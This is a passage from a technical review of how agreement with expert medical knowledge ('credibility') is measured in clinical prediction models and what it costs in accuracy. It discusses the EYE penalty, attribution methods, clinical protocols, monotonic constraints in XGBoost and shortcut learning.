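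A high score also doesn't prove that the list was right. In intensive-care data with 130 inputs, including 16 known factors, a random ranking would score about 0.15. A model trained with the EYE penalty and a randomly shuffled list scored 0.589. Wang and colleagues suspect collinearity, because listed and unlisted inputs overlapped so much that the data supported either set. This explanation suggests that they scored the model against the shuffled list. If so, the model agreed fairly well with a random list.

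### Direction of effects

Direction measures start with experts stating whether each known factor should raise or lower the risk. The simplest score is the share of factors whose effect in the model is in the expected direction. If experts expect five factors to raise the risk and four of them have positive weights, the score is 0.8.

Business researchers worked on measuring agreement with existing knowledge before the 2018 definition of credibility. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011), Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues proposed judging models on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability. A model is justifiable if it agrees with existing knowledge of the field. They introduced a metric for justifiability and applied it to credit scoring and to churn, the loss of customers to competitors. Unlike credibility, justifiability doesn't include accuracy,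 so a fully justifiable model can still predict too poorly to be useful.

An expert can check a logistic regression model just by reading the signs of its weights. *Domain knowledge integration in data mining using decision tables* describes this check for churn models, along with one for decision trees and rule-based models. The second check converts the model into a table of conditions and predictions, and an algorithm then searches for places where the prediction moves the wrong way. For a neural network, a tester can raise one input at a time in real patients' records and see whether the predicted risk falls.

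The tester also has to try unusual values. In *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (2023), Park, Megahed and colleagues built a model to predict whether a company would win a contract at a given price. The model was more than 90% accurate on new data, and its predicted chance of winning fell as the price rose, as the sales staff expected. But at high prices, which were missing from the training data, the trend became erratic or almost reversed.

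A model gets a perfect score if none of its effects contradicts the experts' expectations. It can do this while making little use of the known factors, because a weight of 0.001 with the right sign counts as much as a weight of 1.2. If the test counts only wrong-way effects, a model that gives every patient the same risk will pass. The billing model will also pass, because its weight on the antibiotic is zero and experts have no expectation about the bill. Some factors have no single right direction. Very low and very high body temperatures are both bad signs, so a rule that risk must rise with temperature would be wrong.

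### Attribution: training networks to look at the right evidence

A neural network has no single weight for each input. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction, and researchers can compare these estimates with evidence that experts have marked as relevant.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used this comparison during training in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their attribution was the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes per small change in an input. They penalized the gradients of inputs that experts considered irrelevant, and reported that the models did much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. In a linear model, the gradient of an input is essentially its weight. As Wang and colleagues point out, the method then amounts to a ridge penalty on the unlisted inputs, so unlike EYE, it doesn't make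 their weights sparse.

*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea of credibility from linear models to neural networks. Its method, CREX, trains networks on film and beer reviews in which people have highlighted the words that justify the review's verdict. To estimate a word's contribution, CREX deletes short phrases containing it and records how much the prediction changes. One penalty discourages contributions from words that were not highlighted. Another pushes the network's prediction towards uncertainty when the highlighted words are removed. For reviews without highlighting, a third penalty favours explanations that rely on few words.

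Du and colleagues scored agreement with the symmetric KL divergence, which compared each word's share of the total contribution with an equal division among the marked words. For one type of network trained on film reviews, the divergence fell from 2.86 to 2.24, while test accuracy hardly changed (93.7% and 93.8%). But the penalty that favours few words lowered the divergence to 2.58 without any marks, so nearly half of the improvement in agreement required no expert knowledge.

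The quality of the marks mattered more than their number. The network was about as accurate on reviews from other collections with 500 annotated reviews as with 1,500. Adding wrong marks at a rate of 10% reduced that accuracy significantly, while leaving out some correct marks reduced it much less. Too heavy a penalty for ignoring the marks worsened both the accuracy and the agreement score.

A perfect divergence of zero would mean that the estimated contributions fall evenly on the marked words and nowhere else. A bad classifier could also achieve this, because the calculation uses absolute values, which drop the direction of each contribution. If the classifier took "miserable" as praise, the word's contribution would still count as agreement with the marking.

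The score compares the experts' marks with an estimate of what the network relies on, so any error in the estimate becomes an error in the score. Suppose a network predicts a high risk of infection if the record contains either the antibiotic or the billing entry, and a patient's record contains both. Deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is still there. The deletion method therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero, although together they determine the prediction.

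Gradients fail in other cases. If the predicted risk jumps when a blood test passes a threshold and is flat on either side, then for almost every patient a tiny change in the result has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the test may determine the prediction. Deletion can also produce records or sentences unlike anything in the training data, and a network may make strange predictions from them. Du and colleagues deleted phrases instead of single words partly for this reason.

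Training on attributions can make these errors worse. The penalty falls when the network stops relying on the wrong input, but also when it still relies on that input in a way the attribution method doesn't detect. Du and colleagues used the same deletion method for training and scoring, so either change could have improved their score. The network's accuracy on 50,000 film reviews from another collection rose from 74.3% to 78.4%, which is better evidence that the network itself had changed.

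### Agreement with a clinical protocol

Hospitals already make many decisions by written rules, and a new model may get patients wrong whom the old rules got right. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, measured this on 768 records of Pima women, a Native American population with high rates of diabetes. Their protocol had two rules:

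- A body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 mg/dL predict diabetes.
- A BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 mg/dL predict no diabetes.

The rules give no prediction for anyone else. Relative accuracy is the share of patients classified correctly by the protocol whom the model also classifies correctly:

relative accuracy = patients whom both get right / patients whom the protocol gets right

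An ordinary neural network scored 0.903. A second network, trained with 2.5 times as much weight on patients whom the protocol classified correctly, scored 0.965. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.5%. The second network found more of the women with diabetes (69% instead of 60%), but its precision fell from 68% to 66%.

A relative accuracy of 1 means that the model makes no mistake that the protocol would have avoided. A model could achieve this by diagnosing diabetes in everyone except the women covered by the second rule. It would be wrong about many healthy women, but these errors would not count because the measure excludes patients for whom the protocol is wrong or gives no answer. Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure needs to be used alongside other performance measures.

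With only two rules, a model also has little to contradict. When *Medical-informed machine learning* used the same rules to filter a neural network's predictions, only 5.5% contradicted them and were discarded.

Relative accuracy compares only decisions, and a model can make the same decision as the protocol for a different reason. Sirocchi and colleagues therefore also proposed a measure of explanation similarity. They fit a small decision tree to the network's predictions and treat each branch as a rule. They then divide each input into intervals at every threshold used in the tree's rules or the protocol's. A rule gets a 1 for each interval it allows and a 0 for each interval it excludes.

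Suppose the tree contains the rule "glucose of at least 140 means diabetes". Both this rule and the protocol's first rule apply to a patient with a BMI of 33 and a glucose level of 150.

| Interval | Protocol | Tree | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI up to 25 | 0 | 1 | no |
| BMI 25–30 | 0 | 1 | no |
| BMI 30 and over | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Glucose up to 100 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Glucose 100–126 | 0 | 0 | yes |
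| Glucose 126–140 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Glucose 140 and over | 1 | 1 | yes |

Four of the seven entries match, so the similarity for this patient is 0.57. The final score is the average over all patients to whom both sets of rules apply. The network trained with the protocol agreed more closely with it than the ordinary network did, regardless of how many rules the tree contained. However, the similarity for this patient would also have been 0.57 with a threshold of 127 instead of 140, even though 127 is almost identical to the protocol's 126. Sirocchi and colleagues plan to weight the intervals by their length or by the number of patients in them.

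This measure has the same weakness as attribution, because the rules come from a tree that only imitates the network. The trees reproduced the networks' predictions with an accuracy above 0.85, so they may have disagreed with the networks on as many as one patient in seven. Even where the predictions match, the tree may derive them differently. A perfect similarity score would therefore show that the tree follows the protocol, but the network might not.

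### Ratings of written explanations

Language models can give written reasons for a prediction, which a doctor can grade. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with RCA, a system in which language models write prediction rules, revise them after errors and check them against statistics from the training data. One test used records of 315 cancer patients with catheters, 32 of whom developed a blood clot.

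Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 10 on four criteria: ease of reading, logic, consistency with medical evidence, and balance between facts for and against the prediction. The evidence criterion comes closest to measuring agreement with medical knowledge. An explanation scores 7 or more on it if all its medical claims are accurate and well supported. Three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five main systems. A language model scored the other explanations, using instructions that had led it to match the doctors' scores 90% of the time.

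Here are the results of those five systems on the clot data.

| System | Correct predictions | Mean evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 87% | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-235B with statistical tools | 19% | 8.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 8.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 8.30 |
| CatBoost | 75% | 7.31 |

The top two systems have nearly the same evidence score, but one was correct for 87% of patients and the other for 19%. A system that always answered "no clot" would be correct for about 90%, which is better than either.

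Some of the wrong predictions probably came from sound general knowledge that didn't fit these patients. The usual cut-off for concern for D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, is 0.50 mg/L, but a quarter of the cancer patients who never developed a clot had levels above 1.12 mg/L. A language model that applies the usual cut-off to such patients will wrongly predict a clot and give a reason that agrees with medical knowledge.

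CatBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, doesn't generate text, so Shao and colleagues gave its predictions and a list of its most important inputs to Qwen3-235B, which wrote the explanations. CatBoost's low score therefore reflects Qwen's writing at least as much as the basis for CatBoost's predictions. Even when a language model explains its own prediction, a rater who reads only the explanation can't check whether it describes how the model reached that prediction.

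Shao and colleagues argue that accuracy and good explanations go together, but their appendix reports no direct correlation between the two when they removed or corrupted some of the data. They also asked clinicians to choose between explanations from RCA and Qwen3-235B. For the clot data, the clinicians preferred RCA's explanations on the evidence criterion 73% of the time. Direct comparison may show differences that scores out of ten miss, but it still assesses only the text of the explanations.

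### Adding accuracy to the score

One remedy is to combine agreement and accuracy in a single number. Park and colleagues express the expert's judgment as a curve, for example the chance of winning a contract at each price. They divide the prices into bands, average the model's predictions in each band, and measure how close these averages come to the expert's curve. Their formula defines closeness as a divergence, which would be zero for identical curves, but their results treat 1 as full agreement, so they presumably reversed the scale. The combined score is the harmonic mean

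2 × accuracy × closeness / (accuracy + closeness)

which is low if either part is very low.

| Method | Accuracy | Closeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's curve alone | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.813 |
| Ordinary model | 0.930 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Model with an added penalty for departing from the curve | 0.925 | 0.714 | 0.798 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 0.862 | 0.920 | 0.889 |

The expert's curve alone scores higher than the model in the third row because its perfect agreement score makes up for its errors. It is wrong about 32% of the contracts, while the model is wrong about 8%. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how serious an error is, but the formula always gives a point of agreement about the same weight as a point of accuracy. The 2018 definition of credibility avoids this by making performance a separate condition that agreement cannot offset.

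### A perfect ranking with half the signs wrong

Suppose a logistic regression for *C. difficile* has b = −5 and the following weights. Experts listed the first four inputs and expect each to raise the risk.

| Input | Weight | Known factor? | Expected direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk antibiotic this week | 3.2 | yes | yes |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 2.2 | yes | yes |
| Any antibiotic this week | −2.0 | yes | no |
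| Hospital stay in the past 90 days | −1.5 | yes | no |
| Billing entry | 0 | no | none expected |

The feature-ranking AP is 1, because all four known factors stand above the billing entry. The direction score is 0.5.

The AUC will hardly fall if nearly all the antibiotics used on the ward are high-risk and nearly all earlier stays are recent. A patient with a high-risk antibiotic and a stay last month has a predicted risk of 4.3%, the same as in a model with weights of 1.2 for the antibiotic and 0.7 for the stay. A language model could truthfully explain that prediction by citing the antibiotic and the recent admission, and a doctor would probably rate the explanation highly. But among patients who have had no antibiotics, the model predicts a risk of 5.7% for one who left hospital six months ago and 1.3% for one who left last month. For a patient on a low-risk antibiotic with no earlier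 stay, it predicts 0.09%, about a seventh of the risk it predicts for someone on no antibiotic.

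## What credibility costs in AUC and average precision: experiments on patient records

To measure how much accuracy a model loses by agreeing with medical knowledge, researchers can train two models on the same patients, push only one towards agreement, and compare their accuracy on new patients. Wang and colleagues did this with the EYE penalty on two sets of hospital records, using lists of known factors. A team at Stanford University did it for prostate cancer by fixing the direction in which nine inputs could move the prediction.

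### The EYE penalty on hospital records

The larger of the two EYE experiments involved predicting *C. difficile* infections in 143,602 adult stays at a US academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. Wang and colleagues wanted only infections caught in the hospital, so they left out patients who went home or tested positive before their third calendar day. Patients tested positive in 1.09% of the included stays, or about 1,565.

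Each day of a stay became a row of 4,739 yes-or-no inputs. These recorded drugs, procedures and wards, whether anyone had taken a measurement such as heart rate, and whether it was in its normal range. Working with infectious disease experts and published studies, the researchers marked 264 of the inputs as known factors. They trained the models on the earlier years and tested them on the most recent one. The models predicted risk every day, but each stay counted only once in the AUC. A patient was classed as high-risk if the predicted risk had ever passed the threshold.

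The other experiment used a public data set from PhysioNet, a collection of medical recordings. It used data from the first two days of 4,000 patients' intensive-care stays to predict who would die in hospital. The 130 inputs included the maximum, mean and minimum of 37 measurements, such as blood glucose, over those two days. For 15 measurements, they also included the most abnormal value in the first 24 hours, because an older bedside score, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), uses these values. The 16 known factors were these 15 values and the patient's age. The researchers kept a random quarter of the patients for testing.

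For each penalty, Wang and colleagues chose the sparsest model that was not significantly worse than the best, as they had in the simulations. They tested significance at the 5% level using 100 random resamples of the validation data. The table gives the chosen models' results on the test data.

| Model | *C. difficile*: feature-ranking AP | *C. difficile*: AUC | ICU deaths: feature-ranking AP | ICU deaths: AUC |
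|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| OWL | 0.028 | 0.548 | 0.108 | 0.794 |

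Among the models that could use every input, EYE agreed best with the experts' list in both experiments. Its AUC was 0.015 lower than the best rival model's for predicting *C. difficile* and 0.008 lower for predicting deaths in intensive care.

A doctor would also have far fewer inputs to review with EYE. In its *C. difficile* model, about 95 inputs had a weight above 1% of the largest weight, compared with about 680 for LASSO and 1,160 for weighted ridge.

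### How much agreement EYE gained

The baseline for a feature-ranking AP of 0.204 is the AP expected from a random ranking. Bestgen's (2015) exact method gives 0.057 for *C. difficile* and 0.153 for the intensive-care data. The usual estimate, the share of hits in the list, gives 0.056 and 0.123. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* shows that this estimate is too low for short lists, because AP uses the precision only at rows that hold a hit, and near the top of a list that hit is a large share of the rows counted so far. The correction matters for LASSO on the intensive-care data, whose AP of 0.131 is slightly better than chance by the usual estimate but slightly worse by the exact one.

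EYE's scores are 3.6 and 4.4 times what chance would give. Wang and colleagues instead compare EYE with the other penalties. They describe its *C. difficile* score as an order of magnitude higher, but it is about six times weighted LASSO's score.

The competing methods' *C. difficile* scores are oddly low. OWL got 0.028, the lowest possible score, which means every known factor ranked below every unlisted input. LASSO's 0.032 is what a model would score with one known factor in first place and the other 263 at the bottom. LASSO and elastic net don't use the list of known factors, so being on it shouldn't lower an input's rank. The cause could be some property of those inputs, such as being rare, or the way the calculation ordered inputs with equal weights. Until the cause is known, chance is a safer baseline than these methods' scores.

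By that standard, the gain is real, but agreement is still far from full. A model would score about 0.204 if it ranked 47 of the 264 known factors at the top and the rest at the bottom. Only about 95 inputs had noticeable weight in the EYE model, so it must have given almost no weight to more than 160 of the known factors. The definition of credibility permits this if those factors were irrelevant to the outcome, but the experiment can't show that they were.

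### Whether EYE lost accuracy

Wang and colleagues conclude that EYE performs on par with the other penalties. In the later thesis, Wang goes further and writes that the work "debunks the notion that credibility comes at the cost of accuracy". The AUCs are consistent with no loss of accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

The gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. If 140 of the 1,000 intensive-care patients in the test set died, an AUC of 0.82 would be uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, by a standard approximation. Two models tested on the same patients share much of this error, so the difference between their AUCs is more certain than either AUC. But the paper reports no confidence intervals for the AUCs or their differences.

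Elastic net's results also give an idea of the noise. With the right setting, elastic net is identical to LASSO, so it should be able to do at least as well, but its AUC was 0.006 lower than LASSO's in one experiment and 0.005 lower in the other. The selection procedure can evidently produce gaps of this size by itself, perhaps because it picks the sparsest acceptable model instead of the most accurate one. This preference for sparsity may also explain part of EYE's shortfall.

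The 2018 definition requires only that the difference be non-significant, which may only mean that the test set was small. For example, in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models to predict credit defaults with and without monotonicity constraints. On 225,277 test loans, constraining XGBoost, a popular program for building models from decision trees, lost a statistically significant 0.1% of its unconstrained AUC. On a test set of only 300 borrowers, it lost 1.1%, but this was not significant because the 95% interval ran from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%.

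To support a claim that credibility causes no loss in AUC or average precision, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, for example 0.01, and then show that the whole interval for the loss lies below that value.

Wang and colleagues also did not report average precision over patients, so it is unclear whether EYE's extra mistakes were near the top of the list. With 100 infected and 10,000 uninfected patients, there are a million pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. A drop of 0.015 in AUC is equivalent to 15,000 more pairs in the wrong order, which could happen if ten infected patients each fell behind 1,500 more uninfected ones. If a hospital can take precautions for only the top 500 patients, a fall from 5,000th place to 6,500th would make no difference, but a fall from the top 100 to about 1,600th would make it miss ten infections it would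 otherwise have caught.

Constraints can cause losses at the top of the ranking in practice. In one of Koklev's data sets, which covered Polish companies, 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt. Constraints reduced the AUC by 2.0% to 2.9%, depending on the software, but reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 13.6% to 16.4%. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, also rose by about 13%. Nothing suggests that EYE did similar damage to the *C. difficile* model, but the model's AUC can't rule that out.

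### What a shuffled list shows

To test the effect of incorrect expert knowledge, Wang and colleagues also trained models with the randomly shuffled list. For *C. difficile*, the model had a feature-ranking AP of 0.031 and an AUC of 0.748. They took the low agreement as evidence that the data can outweigh a bad list. In the intensive-care experiment, however, the feature-ranking AP was 0.589 with the shuffled list, not far below the 0.671 with the real one.

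Their explanation, collinearity, is plausible because most measurements appear in the inputs several times in slightly different forms. For heart rate, the SAPS value is the most abnormal reading in the first 24 hours, and the inputs also include the unlisted maximum, mean and minimum over 48 hours. If the shuffled list happens to include the maximum heart rate, EYE can move weight to it from the SAPS value with little loss of accuracy.

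The AP of 0.589 almost certainly measures agreement with the shuffled list, because even LASSO, which doesn't penalise the true known factors more than other inputs, scored only 0.131 against the real one. A high feature-ranking AP therefore mainly shows that EYE favoured the factors it was given. Most of the agreement on the intensive-care data would have appeared with almost any list. The AUC is better evidence that the real list contained useful knowledge, since it was 0.815 with the real list and 0.792 with the shuffled one.

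Those AUCs also cast doubt on the paper's statement that EYE does not perform worse when the expert is wrong. With the shuffled list, EYE's AUC was 0.031 below LASSO's, almost four times the shortfall with the real list. This figure is rough because it comes from a single shuffle and 1,000 test patients, but it suggests that bad advice lowers EYE's AUC.

### Nine rules for prostate cancer

The Stanford study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), required a different kind of agreement. It predicted whether men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. The 85,432 patients came from the National Cancer Database, a register of cancer cases in the United States. All were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy, and 74.9% survived the ten years.

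The researchers first trained models without any medical guidance and examined how predicted survival changed as they varied one input at a time. For cancer stage, they set every test patient's stage to the lowest value, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each higher value. Doctors expect survival to fall or stay level as the stage gets worse, but the resulting curve went up and down. This happened even with 68,345 training patients, and in ranges with many patients as well as those with few.

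To find out which curves should run in one direction, Vallon and colleagues sent a survey to five clinicians. It asked what an increase in each input would do to a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. Where a majority named the same direction, the team discussed the input further with its main clinical collaborator. Nine inputs remained, and survival should fall as any of them rises:

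- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses
- the stage of the original tumour, of the lymph nodes and of distant spread, and an overall stage group
- the highest level before treatment of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

### How a tree-based model keeps to a rule

The team trained its models with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions, such as whether a patient's PSA level is above 10, and these lead to a leaf with a number. The sum of the numbers from all the trees determines the predicted probability. XGBoost builds the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

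A developer sets the constraints by writing 1, −1 or 0 for each input. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, −1 means that raising the input never raises the prediction if all other inputs stay the same. The prostate models had −1 for the nine inputs and no constraint on the others.

As the program grows a tree, it tries many questions that would each split a group of patients in two, and it picks the one that improves the predictions most. *RUMBoost* (2024), a paper on tree-based models of people's choices, explains that for a constrained input, the program considers a split only if the values on the two sides are in the required order.

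That check isn't enough, because each side can split again, and a later leaf on the low side might predict a higher value than one on the high side. The program therefore also has to limit the values of later leaves. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM, a similar program, did this at the time. Suppose the prediction must rise with an input, and the first split gives 0.3 on the low side and 0.6 on the high side. LightGBM used the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for all later leaves on the low side and a floor for all those on the high side, so no later split could break the rule.

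Under the constraint, each tree's output rises or stays flat as the input rises, so the sum of the trees can't fall either. The constraint therefore holds for the whole model and every patient, whereas the EYE penalty only discourages some patterns of weights.

The midpoint can rule out predictions that the medical rule allows. In the example by Auguste and colleagues, a second input then divides the high side into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. Some cases on the low side have a true value of 0.7 and differ from those in the 0.8 leaf only in the constrained input. The rule allows a prediction of 0.7 for them, but the ceiling limits it to 0.45. The paper offers a fast method that raises the ceiling to 0.5 and a slower one that allows 0.7.

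Some of the performance lost to a constraint can therefore come from the software, even if the medical knowledge is right. On census data, the best method in the paper reduced the prediction loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at the best point, so the software's share of the lost performance may be small. According to XGBoost's documentation, its faster tree-building methods can also leave constrained trees too shallow, because they consider only a limited number of splits and the constraints may rule out all of them.

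### Equal accuracy with and without the rules

The constrained and unconstrained prostate models both had an AUC of 0.77 when trained on all 68,345 patients, and the constrained model's curves no longer went up and down. Because the AUCs are rounded, they could still differ by almost 0.01, which is more than the gap between EYE and LASSO on either set of hospital records.

The study's learning curves are stronger evidence. For each of 18 training-set sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients, Vallon and colleagues drew 300 random training sets, trained both kinds of model on each, and tested them on the same 17,087 patients. With 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models had higher AUC and average precision, averaged over the runs. From 300 patients upwards, the two curves overlapped on both measures. Averages over 300 runs depend little on which patients were in any one training set,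 so a large undetected loss in either measure is unlikely.

The average precision in this study gives little information about the top of a list when the outcome is rare, so the gap left by the *C. difficile* experiment remains. The models predicted survival, and about three in four patients survived. If survival was the positive class, a random ranking would score about 0.75.

Vallon and colleagues then reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival had to rise or stay flat with age, stage and the other constrained inputs. These models did significantly worse than the unconstrained ones at every training-set size. Constraints can therefore reduce performance, and the correct ones did not because they fitted the data. But reversing nine strong effects at once is an extreme error, and the experiment does not show whether a single wrong constraint on a weak input would noticeably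 lower the AUC.

The two models had equal AUCs but made different predictions. The researchers took pairs of patients, one who survived and one who did not, and counted how often the models ranked them differently. This share fell as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero. When two models have the same AUC, each must correctly order half of the pairs they disagree on. If they disagree on 6% of pairs, the constraints correct the order of 3% and make it wrong for another 3%. Any two separately trained models would disagree on some pairs, but the curves for stage and PSA show that the constraints also changed how the model used its inputs. The models differed enough for the team to ask clinicians which one they preferred.

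### When agreement should be free

A constraint can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, because it only rules out some of the models that the program could have chosen. On new patients, it can improve or worsen predictions. With 100 training patients, a few deaths among men with early cancers can lead an unconstrained model to predict higher risk for early cancers than for advanced ones. A correct constraint prevents this mistake. With thousands of patients, an unconstrained model avoids it too, and the advantage disappears, as it did in the prostate study. A false constraint rules out the models that fit the true pattern, however much data there is, which is why the reversed constraints did harm at every training set size.

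In the intermediate case, underspecification, several models are equally accurate, and requiring agreement with medical knowledge doesn't reduce accuracy as long as one of them agrees. Many different models could fit the prostate data equally well. The stage group, for instance, largely summarises the other three stage inputs, so a model can have a smoother curve for one of them and compensate through its curves for the others.

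For known factors, the condition is that the inputs that lose weight add nothing to the prediction once the known factors are in the model. Strong correlation doesn't guarantee this. The antibiotic and its billing entry, for example, differ in 1 patient out of 100. If they differ in 1% of infected patients and 1% of uninfected ones, swapping one for the other can affect at most 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The AUC can therefore change by at most 0.02, and will probably change by far less.

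But infections are about as rare as mismatches. Each 1,000 patients would include about 11 infections and 10 mismatches, so all 10 mismatches could be in infected patients. This might happen if the pharmacy also created the billing entry whenever a doctor ordered a drug for suspected *C. difficile*. The two inputs would still match in 99% of patients, but removing the billing entry would lower the AUC a great deal.

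Wang tested a method with no safeguard against this danger. It deletes every unlisted input whose correlation with any known factor exceeds a threshold, then trains a ridge model on the remaining inputs. Here are the results for the intensive-care patients, with EYE for comparison.

| Method | Feature-ranking AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delete above a correlation of 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.789 |
| Delete above 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.782 |
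| Delete above 0.4 | 0.541 | 0.760 |
| EYE | 0.671 | 0.815 |

Here each step towards agreement with the experts' list lowered the AUC. Wang's explanation is that two inputs can be equally correlated with a known factor even though only one adds information about the outcome. The deletion method treats them alike. EYE uses the outcome and the list together, so it can keep the useful input and drop the other.

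Models that used only known factors performed even worse. For *C. difficile*, the AUC fell to 0.598, so most of the other models' predictive power came from unlisted inputs. That figure may underestimate how well known factors can predict, because only about ten of the 264 had a weight of more than 1% of the largest one. In the intensive-care data, all 16 known factors had noticeable weight, and the AUC was 0.754, which is 0.061 below EYE's.

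Koklev's five data sets show how the cost of monotonicity constraints varies. The table gives the range over three programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

| Data set | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
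| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large data sets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constraints. The number of cases can't fully explain this, because the German data set is by far the smallest and showed no clear loss. The Polish models were constrained by 41 rules about financial ratios, chosen from economic reasoning and checked against the training data. Some of those rules may be untrue at the extremes, where an unusually high ratio could be as bad a sign as an unusually low one. Koklev likewise expects a larger loss when constraints conflict with the real relationships. A hospital that turns a long list of textbook risk factors into constraints would run the same risk. The nine that the Stanford team selected with its clinicians are a much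 more cautious test.

Requiring a model to agree with medical knowledge can also lower its AUC by removing a shortcut. If a hospital tests patients on a certain ward more often, the ward code will predict positive tests there, and a model that has to favour antibiotics over ward codes will score worse on that hospital's own records. Removing such inputs after an audit can lower AUC for the same reason. The drop may disappear or become a gain at a hospital with a different testing routine.

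## Whether credible models hold up when correlations change

Suppose the hospital replaces its pharmacy software, and the new program doesn't create a billing entry for each high-risk antibiotic. The antibiotic, billing, split and opposed models gave nearly the same predictions while the drug and the billing entry appeared together, but their predictions now differ for a patient on the antibiotic.

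| Model | Predicted risk with the old software | Predicted risk with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic model | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Split model | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Billing model | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Opposed model | 2.2% | 14.2% |

The billing model gives every patient the same risk, so its AUC falls to 0.5. The split model still ranks patients correctly but underestimates the risk, and the opposed model overestimates it more than sixfold. Only the antibiotic model is unaffected. The billing entry was a shortcut, a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere.

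### Why known factors might be more stable

High-risk antibiotics kill gut bacteria that normally suppress *C. difficile*. This happens in any hospital, but the link between the bill and the infection depends on one program. If known factors are mostly causes and shortcuts are mostly by-products of local routine, a model that agrees with medical knowledge should lose less accuracy when used at another hospital.

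*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind. If a new setting changes the inputs but not the effect of the direct causes on the outcome, a model that uses only those causes has the best possible worst-case performance. But the worst case may never occur, and in milder cases the other inputs may still help.

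A known factor's link with the outcome can also change. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure wherever they are used. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also linked with higher mortality, and the strength of that link depends on each hospital's prescribing policy. A doctor could reasonably list vasopressors as a known factor for death in intensive care, but the weight a model learns for them at one hospital might be wrong at another that prescribes them more freely.

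### A shortcut that fits perfectly

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, asked whether the EYE penalty could protect a model from shortcuts that nobody has identified. In one of their examples, a network grades knee arthritis from X-rays. If patients who have trouble walking are more often X-rayed with a mobile scanner, the network may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

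They reduce the problem to three inputs. C is a known concept, such as a finding that radiologists look for. U is an unknown concept, which also matters but isn't on anyone's list. S is the shortcut. The outcome is C + U, and in the training data S always equals C. The prediction

(1 − t)C + U + tS

is then perfect for every value of t, because the two terms containing t cancel out. The sum of the squared weights is (1 − t)² + 1 + t², which is smallest at t = 0.5. A developer who picks the perfect fit with the smallest squared weights therefore gets a model that relies equally on the known concept and the shortcut.

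When S and C differ, the prediction is wrong by t(S − C). For example, if C = 2 and U = 1, the right answer is 3. With t = 0.5, the model predicts 3 when S = 2, but 2 when S = 0.

With C as the only known factor, the EYE penalty is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1, so it favours the model without the shortcut. The LASSO penalty is 2 for every t between 0 and 1.

A developer could also avoid the shortcut by using C alone. The table compares the mean squared errors, assuming each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and U is unrelated to the other two.

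| Model | S equals C | S unrelated to C | S equals −C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and U (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, U and half the shortcut (t = 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| U and the shortcut (t = 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

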